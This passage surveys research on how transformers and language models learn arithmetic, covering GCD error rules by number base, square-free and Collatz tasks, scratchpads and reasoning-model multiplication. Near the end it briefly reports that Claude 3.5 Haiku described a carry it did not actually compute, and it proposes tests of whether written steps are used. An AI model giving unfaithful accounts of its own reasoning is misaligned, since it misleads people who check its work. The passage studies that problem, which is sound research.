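For short sums, the evidence seems to favor an algorithm over a collection of partial rules, mainly because researchers can set the answer to a chosen value and because the same few neurons work across very different tasks. None of these studies describes a comparable procedure for multiplication, so partial rules remain the more plausible explanation there. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that there is still no unified account of how language models do arithmetic.

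A more decisive test would remove everything that an account doesn't describe. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) does this for small models trained on modular addition and subtraction. It keeps only the average and five Fourier components of the neurons' activations, and separately removes only those five components. The results confirm that the models rely on them. A similar test on Llama would keep only the circles at every layer where the model represents the operands or their sum. If Llama still added correctly, the remaining rules would be unnecessary. If it failed on only some sums, the failures would show which sums depend on additional rules.

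## Forecasting individual errors in number-theory tasks

The forecasts for multiplication concern only positions, such as the first or last digit of a product. In a few tasks from number theory, researchers have found rules exact enough to predict the wrong number a model will write. What a model gets wrong in these tasks depends on the base used to write the numbers.

### What the last digits reveal in each base

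In base 10, the last digit of a number shows whether 2, 5 or 10 divides it, because every other digit stands for a multiple of ten. The last two digits do the same for 4 and 25, which both divide 100.

Divisibility by 3, by contrast, depends on every digit. Every power of ten leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. Someone who knows all the digits but one can say only that the number has a 30% or 40% chance of being divisible by 3, depending on what those digits are.

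In base 30, a number's last digit shows whether it is divisible by 2, 3 or 5, while in base 31 it shows whether the number is divisible by 31 but gives no information about smaller primes. The same question about the same number can therefore have a high information score in one base and a score near zero in another.

### Greatest common divisors

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers is the largest whole number that divides both. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained small transformers to find it for random pairs of numbers up to one million, with one token per digit. Three rules describe almost everything the models answered:

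1. A model gives the same answer to all pairs with the same GCD.
2. The answer is right only if the GCD is a product of primes that divide the base.
3. Otherwise, the answer is the largest such product that divides the GCD.

For example, 60 and 90 have a GCD of 30, or 2 × 3 × 5. The base-10 model predicts 10 because it has not learned to detect the factor 3. The base-2 model predicts 2, the base-31 model predicts 1, and only a base such as 30 gives the right answer. The base-10 model also detects powers of 2 only up to 16, so it predicts 16 when the GCD is 32.

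The rules also predict overall accuracy. Two random numbers have a GCD of k with probability 6/(π²k²), so 61% of pairs have a GCD of 1. The fourth column below is the sum of these probabilities over every GCD that the second rule allows.

| Base | Prime factors | Correct GCDs from 1 to 100 | Accuracy from the rules | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 81.1% | 81.6% |
| 10 | 2, 5 | 13 | 84.4% | 84.7% |
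| 11 | 11 | 2 | 61.3% | 61.8% |
| 30 | 2, 3, 5 | 27 | 95.0% | 94.7% |
| 31 | 31 | 2 | 60.9% | 61.3% |
| 420 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 38 | 97.0% | 96.8% |

(Charton's appendix gives 88.6% for base 10, apparently because its formula combines the primes incorrectly. The direct sum fits the measurement much better.)

Accuracy on random pairs overstates how much some of these models learned. The base-31 model almost always answers 1 and is still right for 61% of pairs. Model size made hardly any difference. In base 30, a model with 300,000 parameters reached 93.3% and one with 714 million reached 93.4%. Scores calculated without using the network predict errors much better in a case like this than they did for multiplication.

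### Changing the training examples

The second rule stopped holding when models were trained longer in large bases. In base 1000, the loss stayed flat for about 100 epochs (of 300,000 examples each), and then the model learned to recognize a GCD of 3 within about five epochs. It then learned the products of 3 with the divisors it already recognized, including 30. Charton therefore extended the second rule to include small primes learned late in training. The first and third rules still held.

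Adding more small numbers to the training data had a larger effect. When every number up to a million is equally likely, 90% are above 100,000. Charton instead made one-digit numbers as common as six-digit ones. In base 10, this raised the number of correct GCDs from 13 to 48, and the model learned the primes 3, 7 and 11. Making large GCDs more common as well raised the count to 65, and to 91 in the best bases. The models still answered with the largest divisor they had learned to recognize.

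The rules no longer predicted the model's answers when all GCDs from 1 to 100 were equally common in training. The base-10 model still grouped pairs with GCDs of 1, 3, 7, 9 and so on into a single class because it could not tell them apart. But over three consecutive epochs, its answer for that class changed from 1 to mostly 19 and then to 73, and its accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% and then to 4%.

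With ordinary training data, 1 is by far the most common GCD in this class and so the best guess, but there is no best guess when the GCDs are equally common. The model had apparently learned the classes from the digits, and the answer for each class from how often each GCD occurred in it.

The number of extra primes also depends on how often the model sees each example. *Emergent properties with repeated examples* (Charton and Kempe, 2024) compares base-1000 models trained on about a billion examples of this task. Models that saw nearly every example only once got 27 GCDs right on average, while models that saw 25 million examples about 42 times each got 62. The information scores are the same for both groups.

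### Square-free numbers

A number is square-free if no square larger than 1 divides it. For example, 30 is square-free, but 12 is not because 4 divides it. The share of square-free numbers is 6/π², or 60.8%, so a model that always answers "square-free" is right 60.8% of the time.

A quarter of all numbers are multiples of 4, and none of these are square-free. A model that answers "not square-free" for multiples of 4 and "square-free" for the rest is 85.8% accurate, 25 points higher than a model that always answers "square-free". Multiples of 4 or 9 make up 1/4 + 1/9 − 1/36 = 1/3 of all numbers, so a model that detects both is 94.1% accurate.

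| What the model can detect | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.8% |
| Whether the number is even | 70.3% |
| Divisibility by 4 | 85.8% |
| Divisibility by 4 and 25 (last two digits in base 10) | 88.8% |
| Divisibility by 4 and 9 (last two digits in base 6) | 94.1% |
| Divisibility by 4, 9 and 25 | 96.8% |

In *Studying number theory with deep learning*, Lowry-Duda (2025) expected an ordinary network to learn these divisibility tests one after another, from which mathematicians would learn little. To hide divisibility by squares, he gave his transformers only the remainders of a number after division by each of the first 100 primes. The remainder after division by 2 shows whether a number is even but not whether 4 divides it. To find that out, a model would have to reconstruct the whole number from its remainders.

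The models reached 70.64%, and further training did not help. This is far below 85.8%, but the second row of the table is the fair comparison. Half of all even numbers are multiples of 4, so only 40.5% of even numbers are square-free, compared with 81.1% of odd ones. Answering "square-free" for odd numbers and "not square-free" for even ones is therefore right 70.3% of the time. The models' extra 0.3 points are within the sampling error for 20,000 numbers, the size of the set for which Lowry-Duda lists the answers.

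However, a rule can closely match a model's accuracy and still mispredict many of its answers, as the parity rule does here. The rule would label half of the 20,000 numbers square-free, but the model labeled about 12,650 of them square-free, including at least 2,650 even numbers. Labeling those even numbers square-free barely lowers the model's accuracy if they have no other small prime factors, because nearly half of such numbers are square-free.

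The Möbius function is 0 for numbers that are not square-free, 1 for square-free numbers with an even number of prime factors, and −1 for square-free numbers with an odd number. Always answering 0 is right 39.2% of the time, the parity rule is right about 50% of the time, and the models reached 51%. They could partly separate 0 from the other two values, but they seemed to guess at random between 1 and −1.

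*On (not) learning the Möbius function* (Pozdnyakov, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It proves that, for large numbers, several standard learning methods cannot do meaningfully better than always predicting 0 unless they use an impractical amount of training or precision. The proof covers inputs given as remainders or as digits in a prime base, and it relies on the Möbius function having almost no correlation with a large family of patterns in those inputs. It does not cover transformers with learned digit representations, though Pozdnyakov expects them to fail too.

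### Collatz steps

The Collatz sequence halves a number n if it is even and replaces it with (3n + 1)/2 if it is odd. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained models to predict a "long step". This starts from an odd number, applies the upward rule until the result is even, and then halves it until it is odd again. From 13, the sequence goes 13, 20, 10, 5, so the answer is 5. With k upward steps and k′ halvings, the answer is

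((3/2)^k × (n + 1) − 1) / 2^k′

The last k + k′ + 1 binary digits of n determine both counts. In binary, 13 is 1101, and every number ending in 1101 takes one upward step and two halvings.

The researchers trained a model for each base from 2 to 57 on about 300 million odd numbers below a trillion. Bases 16, 24 and 32 reached 99.7%, and base 10 more than 95%. Most odd bases ended at one of a few levels:

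| Accuracy | Bases | Combinations (k, k′) learned |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | (1, 1) |
| 37% | 11 | Also (2, 1) |
| 55–57% | 5, 13, 19 and others | Also (1, 2) and (3, 1) |
| 70–72% | 7, 21, 27 and others | Also (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 1) |

Each level is the share of numbers whose combinations the models have learned so far. For instance, a quarter of odd numbers take one upward step and one halving. The models got nearly all numbers with learned combinations right and nearly all others wrong.

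The wrong answers also follow a pattern. The base-11 model has learned only one halving after one upward step, so for 13 the rule predicts 10, twice the right answer. In most odd bases, about 70% of the wrong answers were exactly the right answer multiplied by 2, 4, 8 or a higher power of two. When a number needed more upward steps than the model had learned, the model usually answered as if the number took the most upward steps it had learned, followed by one halving. Charton and Narayanan say in their abstract that over 90% of errors can be explained, and in their discussion they give an average of 97%.

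In even bases, an error can count as "explained" even when the rule predicts only the approximate size of the wrong answer, not all its digits. In base 26, only 328 of 10,675 errors were an exact power of two times the right answer. Another 6,004 were within 0.1% of such a multiple but not exact, because the model nearly always ended its answer with an odd digit, as in every training example. In the most accurate bases, the few errors mostly had the right digits at both ends and wrong ones in the middle, much like GPT-4's answers to multiplication problems.

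The choice of base explains only part of what the models learned. In base 24, the last digit determines the last three binary digits. In an odd base, even the last two binary digits depend on every digit of the number, so anyone forecasting from small sets of digits would expect the model to fail. Yet the base-9 model got 83% of the answers right, which required it to distinguish binary endings six or seven digits long.

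Charton and Narayanan call this a mystery. They considered whether models first convert the number to binary, but only eight of the 108 models they trained to convert between bases exceeded 98% accuracy. Conversion may be easier on a smaller scale. In *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026), transformers asked for a single digit of a converted number below 1,000 were right 99.8% of the time.

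Two other results contradict what the data would suggest. The odd-base models never exceeded 25% when asked only for the two counts, k and k′, although the same kind of model had learned to distinguish many more combinations while predicting the full answer. Nearly all odd-base models fell to almost zero when the researchers made large values of k more common in training, even though a similar change had helped with common divisors.

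### Shortcuts or partial understanding

Charton and Narayanan conclude that their models "do not rely on shortcuts" and instead learn deep mathematical properties of the problem. This is partly right. Even the base-3 model, which treats every number as if it took one upward step and one halving, does that calculation correctly on numbers that were not in its training data, but it lacks a test for when a different calculation is needed.

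The rule is still a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues, because its success depends on how common the easy cases are. A test with equally many numbers from each class would sharply lower the base-3 model's score. Similarly, for greatest common divisors, the base-10 model is right 84.7% of the time on random pairs but only about 13% when all GCDs from 1 to 100 are equally common.

The more useful question seems to be whether a model can be right about a subset for the right reason. The answer 10 for 60 and 90 is wrong, but it is a common divisor, which suggests partial understanding. But the model trained on equally common GCDs answered 73 for pairs that 73 does not divide. It had learned which pairs to group together without learning that the answer must divide both numbers. The evidence for partial understanding is stronger in the Collatz models, because their wrong answers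 come from a correct calculation with the wrong number of steps.

### Forecasts made before and after training

Researchers found the rules for common divisors, square-free numbers and Collatz steps by studying trained models. Charton inferred his three rules for common divisors from the models' answers and revised one when it failed for larger bases. Lowry-Duda first suspected that his models were reconstructing the number from its remainders. He found the role of parity only after training another model on the remainders for 2 and 3 alone, which reached 70.1% accuracy. Charton and Narayanan noticed the binary endings in their results and then proved why they matter.

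A rule found this way can still predict how a model will answer new questions, and the GCD rules do so for any pair of numbers. But researchers have to train a model first to find out which divisors or combinations it has learned. Before training, the base gives a good idea of which divisors the model will learn first, but the late primes and the odd-base Collatz models would have been surprises.

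In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) wrote down predictions before training. They covered how many training numbers a model needs in each base to reach 90% accuracy on a single Collatz step, which is n/2 for even numbers and 3n + 1 for odd ones.

The forecast depends on carries. To compute 3n + 1, the model has to triple each digit and add the carry from the digit below, which is 0, 1 or 2. In base 6, the incoming carry never affects the outgoing one. For example, a digit of 5 gives 15, 16 or 17, all of which pass on a carry of 2. For odd numbers, each digit of the output therefore depends on at most two neighbouring digits of the input. In base 8, 15, 16 and 17 pass on carries of 1, 2 and 2, so a carry can affect more distant digits.

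Gomezjurado Gonzalez predicted that bases divisible by 3 would need less training data. The rival prediction was that bases with shorter numbers would need less, which favoured base 8 over base 6. In the experiment, base 6 needed about 410 training numbers and base 8 about 6,200. All three comparisons planned in advance supported Gomezjurado Gonzalez's carry-based prediction.

A second experiment tested whether bases divisible by 3 have some other advantage. It replaced 3n + 1 with 5n + 1, so by the carry argument, bases divisible by 5 should do better. Training then took about 470 numbers in base 10 and about 10,000 in base 6.

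The forecast does not explain why base 24 needed about five times as much data as base 6, since the carry measure is zero for both. It also did not predict particular wrong answers. In bases 8 and 16, models trained on slightly too little data made more mistakes on odd numbers with long runs of digits that pass a carry along, but that analysis came after training. Models in every base reached full accuracy with enough data, so the forecast concerned how much data a model needs, not which errors would remain.

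## Whether the forecasts hold when models write out their steps

Most of the models described so far had to answer immediately. A model that first writes a scratchpad, or chain of thought, can use what it has already written as well as the question. The scores linking the question's digits to the answer's digits stay the same, but they no longer describe the predictions the model has to make.

### How a written carry changes the score

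In the earlier example 48 × 39 = 1872, the second-last digit was the hardest because it depends on all four digits of the question. A model that uses the schoolbook method first writes two partial products, 48 × 9 = 432 and 48 × 3 = 144. The second shifts one place to the left, so the second-last digit of the answer is 3 + 4 = 7. Two written digits determine it exactly, as they do for every pair of two-digit numbers.

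The model still has to find the 3 in 48 × 9 = 432. It multiplies 8 × 9 = 72, writes the 2 and carries the 7. Then it multiplies 4 × 9 = 36 and adds the carry to get 43. The table shows how uncertain this digit is on average across all numbers from 0 to 99 and all multipliers from 0 to 9.

| What we know | Uncertainty about the tens digit of the partial product (bits) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.26 |
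| The 8 and the 9 | 2.36 |
| The 4 and the 9 | 1.82 |
| The 4, the 9 and the written carry | 0 |

Once we know the 4 and the 9, the carry provides the remaining 1.82 bits. The carry depends only on the 8 and the 9. The written steps add no information, but they split the calculation into predictions that each need only two or three earlier tokens.

*Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) breaks multiplication by a single digit into similar steps. The model multiplies two digits, adds the previous carry, extracts a digit from the result and attaches it to the left of the answer. There are only 100 possible digit products and fewer than 350 possible sums of a product and a carry, so a model could memorize them all and use them to multiply numbers of any length. At this scale, a memorized shortcut is effectively the same as a step of the procedure. The hard part is finding the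 right digit at each step and repeating the steps through the whole number.

### Early failures with scratchpads

Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on multiplication questions with the full working written out in a "scratchpad". The model was nearly perfect on the problem sizes in its training data and failed on larger ones, as it did when trained only on questions and answers. Training for 30,000 steps, which cost $40,000, did not help. The patterns the researchers had forecast for the first and last digits appeared with and without scratchpads.

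They then checked every intermediate value that the models wrote, and sorted the errors into three kinds:

- A local error is a wrong result from correct inputs.
- A propagation error is a correct calculation with wrong inputs.
- A restoration error is a correct value from a wrong calculation.

Values that needed few steps were almost always right, and the share of fully correct values fell towards zero as the number of steps grew. Propagation errors were usually more common than local ones. Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models could do single steps but could not combine them. However, we would also expect propagation errors from a model that follows its own working. If it carries 6 instead of 7 in 48 × 9, the next line should be 36 + 6 = 42, a correct sum with a wrong input. One early slip can cause many such errors.

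Another result suggests that GPT-3 did not always follow its written steps. On four-digit by two-digit multiplication, a size it had not trained on, 82.3% of its correct final answers came after at least one error in the steps. Dziri and colleagues suspect it had often seen these questions with their answers in its original training text. This seems unlikely for most of the questions, since there are 810,000 of them. Dziri and colleagues also count any value missing from the reference solution as an error, so some of the steps they counted as wrong may have been unusual but harmless.

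### Two scratchpads for adding four numbers

A scratchpad only makes a digit easier to predict if it contains the right intermediate results. *Shattered Compositionality* compares two formats for sums of four numbers, using 811 + 856 + 239 + 313 = 2219 as an example. The shorter format groups the digits by column before the answer:

100(8 + 8 + 2 + 3) + 10(1 + 5 + 3 + 1) + 1(1 + 6 + 9 + 3)

The longer format also writes the column totals, 100(21) + 10(10) + 1(19).

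The model needed about 60,000 training steps without a scratchpad, about 10,000 with the shorter format and 1,000 with the longer one. In the shorter format, the last digit of the answer still depends on four digits, and any three of them give no information about it. That format helps by putting these digits side by side, which does not change their score. In the longer format, the last digit is a copy of the 9 in 19, so one earlier token has a score of 1.

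The order of learning changed less than the speed. With the shorter format, the model still learned the digits from the leading one down, while with the longer format it learned the leading digit first and the other three at nearly the same time. The last digit of the answer can't become reliable before the column totals do, because at test time the model has to write the 19 itself, which requires adding four digits. A forecast based on the final line alone would wrongly put the last digit first, because in that line the model only has to copy it.

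Zhao and colleagues take the results as evidence that scratchpads do not restore the human order of learning. This holds for both formats, but the order matters less when the model learns three of the four digits at almost the same time.

### Five ways of multiplying

Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on multiplication with different kinds of written steps. The standard method uses two partial products, as above. The lattice method multiplies each pair of digits separately, so 12 × 34 becomes 300 + 40 + 60 + 8. The Egyptian method doubles the first number repeatedly and adds the multiples it needs. Since 34 = 2 + 32, it finds 12 × 34 by adding 12 × 2 = 24 and 12 × 32 = 384.

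In the table, the total entropy is the average per step multiplied by the number of steps.

| Method | Steps | Average entropy per step (bits) | Total entropy (bits) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 1 | 11.12 | 11.1 | 73.12% |
| Standard multiplication | 3 | 7.84 | 23.5 | 86.32% |
| Repeated addition | 3 | 5.83 | 17.5 | 91.31% |
| Lattice | 5 | 5.11 | 25.6 | 94.41% |
| Egyptian | 8 | 3.21 | 25.7 | 98.31% |

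Deng and colleagues conclude that models do best when the steps have low entropy. They say the best method has the lowest "aggregate entropy", but this is true only if "aggregate" means the average, because the answer-only method has the lowest total entropy and the worst accuracy.

The number of steps explains the results almost as well as entropy per step does. Only one comparison separates the two explanations. Standard multiplication and repeated addition both have three steps, but repeated addition has lower entropy per step and is five points more accurate. That gap is larger than we would expect from the choice of test questions, but the comparison may not be fair. The paper describes repeated addition as adding 12 thirty-four times, which is hard to fit into three steps. If the models wrote out the whole sum, they had much more text to work with than they did in standard multiplication.

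Entropy per step has the same weakness as subgroup entropy, since it depends on the results and not on what the model needs to compute them. A more direct explanation is the number of earlier digits that each new digit depends on. When a model doubles a number, each digit of the result depends on the digit above it and on whether the next digit to the right is at least 5, so a carry never travels further than one column. Each product in the lattice method depends on two digits, while a partial product in standard multiplication, such as 12 × 4, depends on three.

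This count would rank the methods in roughly the order of their accuracy. By the same count, though, the last step of the Egyptian method is not easy, because it can require adding six numbers. Measuring errors line by line would show whether the models' remaining mistakes occur in that step.

### Long multiplication by reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested eight leading models on 500 multiplications of numbers with up to 15 significant digits. They ran some models twice, once with long reasoning and once with little or none. They counted an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right.

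| Model | Accuracy with little or no reasoning | Accuracy with long reasoning | Average tokens with long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| GPT OSS 120B | – | 87.2% | 1,820 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.2% | 64.2% | 5,789 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 20.2% | 63.6% | 6,921 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 42.2% | 11,901 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.6% | 27.8% | 13,698 |

Every model tested both with and without written steps did better with them, and GPT-5 went from failing most questions to getting nearly all of them right. How much the models wrote does not explain the differences between them. The two Gemini models wrote the most and did worst, although they were the only ones of the eight that split numbers into single-digit tokens.

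About 15% of the questions had six digits or fewer between the two operands, so the scores without reasoning, from 14% to 23%, are close to what we would expect from models that can multiply three-digit numbers but not much longer ones. The paper also measures roughly what share of the first 15 digits are right before the first error. Without long reasoning, the wrong answers had about the first three or four digits right on average, which fits the forecast that a model can estimate the leading digits without the full calculation. With long reasoning, the average was about 12 for GPT-5 but still only about 4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. We can't check the corresponding forecast for the last digits, because the test leaves out everything after the fifteenth.

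Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators or code, but they could not check what GPT-5 and Gemini did before answering. Bai and colleagues raise the same doubt about proprietary models that multiply well. The openly available models are more reliable evidence because anyone can run them without tools, and GPT OSS 120B still got 87.2% right. All these models date from 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones, which would probably score higher.

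These results weaken a theoretical argument in *Faith and Fate*. If each of n steps goes wrong independently with probability ε, the chance that all are right is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls exponentially as n grows. Multiplying two nine-digit numbers takes 81 digit products, and a model that got each one right 99% of the time would get all 81 right only 44% of the time. To match GPT-5's accuracy on such numbers without correcting any mistakes, a model would need an error rate of about 0.03% per product.

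Dziri and colleagues also considered a chain of steps in which the model returns to a correct value with probability at most c after a mistake. Accuracy over a long chain is then at most about c / (c + ε). They assumed c is tiny, which is reasonable if a model recovers only by luck, but a model that checks its working can recover much more often. With ε at 1% and c at 20%, the limit is 95%.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) shows how a model might come to write out its steps. The researchers trained transformers on a mixture of multiplications with and without the steps. When a tenth or a quarter of the examples included the steps, a model that always chose the most probable token got almost nothing right. When the researchers sampled its answers at random, accuracy in some runs rose to about the share of training examples with steps. Presumably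 the model wrote out the steps that often and was right nearly every time it did. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, then raised accuracy from about 0 to 100%. The model could already multiply by writing out the steps but rarely did so, and no score for the answer's digits would have shown this.

### Shortcuts when the steps stay unwritten

The limit on the length of numbers models can multiply has moved much less without written steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models it tested solve more than 90% of three-digit multiplications without reasoning, but that leading models still can't do five-digit multiplication. In 2023, GPT-4 solved 59% of three-digit multiplications. Implicit chain of thought can extend the limit, as it did for nine-digit numbers.

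Lin, Xie and colleagues (*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, 2025) studied what a model does internally when it must carry out several steps at once. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on problems such as a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, where the model must give c immediately. They replaced each result with its remainder after division by 23 so that every number would fit into one token.

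When the equations always appeared in the order of the calculation, the model solved every problem of up to five steps. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step ones, although it had never seen any that long. Patching experiments showed that it stored each intermediate result at the end of its equation and used it in the next. When the researchers stopped each token from attending beyond the current equation, the model could no longer solve the problems.

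The table gives the results with the equations in their normal order. A model trained on the same kind of problems with the equations shuffled did much worse, and its accuracy depended on how many equations subtract a variable, as in b = 3 − a.

| Length of problem | No variable subtracted | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 100% | 83% | 35% |
| 4 steps | 100% | 33% | 8% |
| 5 steps | 92% | 20% | 4% |

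The last figure is no better than guessing among 23 numbers. Lin and colleagues suggest that the model combines the numbers into one sum. In the example above, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 gives the correct answer, 9, without working out a or b. But if the second equation is b = 3 − a, the 6 and the 2 change sign, and the answer becomes 4 + 3 − 6 − 2.

A second subtracted variable would change their signs back. The sign of an early number therefore depends on whether an odd or even number of later equations subtract a variable. This is a parity problem, which is hard for transformers to learn. In the training data, a quarter of the steps after the first subtracted a variable, so about 32% of five-step problems had no subtracted variables after the first step. The model trained on shuffled equations got about 40% of five-step problems right, and most of those were problems of this kind.

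This is a shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' sense, because it works on common cases and fails on others for a clear reason. The result also shows that a transformer can learn either a stepwise method or a shortcut for the same arithmetic, depending on how the researchers order the equations.

Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models that had to answer three-step problems directly. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% as more equations subtracted a variable. It did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two. All four models tested date from 2024, and the test doesn't rule out that subtracting a variable is simply harder. But a model that writes down each variable's value should not need the shortcut, because the next equation then depends on two known numbers and a sign.

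### Word problems with extra clauses

Models can still fail when they write out their steps. Zhao and colleagues took 50 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems, and added one to six clauses to each. For example, they added customers to a question about a boy who sells DVDs to several customers, so the final sum had more terms. They tested ten open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, including three specialized in mathematics. All ten became less accurate as the number of clauses grew.

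Some of this decline would occur without any shortcuts. If each clause adds two steps and a model gets 98% of steps right, adding six clauses lowers its accuracy by more than a fifth. To show that something else is going wrong, the researchers would have to compare the models' actual decline with the decline expected from their error rate per step.

The individual mistakes are more informative. One model wrote 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 5 + 3 + 4 + 6 = 32 in a single step, when the sum is 28. Another added 64, 256, 32, 32, 16, 48, 64, 48 and 32 one number at a time but included 48 three times instead of twice. A third left 100 kg of guavas out of a total and also added the remaining numbers incorrectly.

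Information scores suggest that the first mistake happened because the model tried to combine eight numbers at once, but they do not explain the second. Each line of that calculation depends only on the running total and the next number, so its score is perfect. The model lost its place in the list, possibly because 48 appears twice. Zhao and colleagues compare such errors with those of their small sorting models, which also repeated or mixed up parts of the input. They say the similarity does not prove that the large models work in the same way.

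### Scoring the working as well as the answer

When a model writes out its steps, a useful forecast has to score each line against everything before it. Suppose a model multiplies two five-digit numbers by writing out the five partial products and then adding them all at once. The middle columns of that addition contain up to five digits each, and knowing any four of them barely helps predict that column's digit in the answer. If the model instead adds each partial product to a running total, every column has two digits and a carry. Based on these scores, the second layout should be easier to learn, and errors in the first should occur in the middle columns. A researcher could make this forecast before training and test it with two models that differ only in layout.

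The same scores are much less useful for judging an off-the-shelf reasoning model. They can't predict which steps it will write, how often it will skip or repeat a step, or whether it will detect a mistake. High accuracy on the last digit also no longer suggests that the model used a shortcut to get the digit directly from the question, because it may have copied the digit from the line above.

The charge of a "false illusion" of reasoning then depends on whether the model uses its written steps to reach the answer. A plausible explanation is not enough to show this, since Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying a 1 that researchers could not find in its internal calculation. A better test is to change a carry in the written steps and let the model continue. If it uses those steps, it should either correct the carry or give the answer that the altered carry implies. If it gives the original answer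 without correcting the carry, it must have reached that answer another way.
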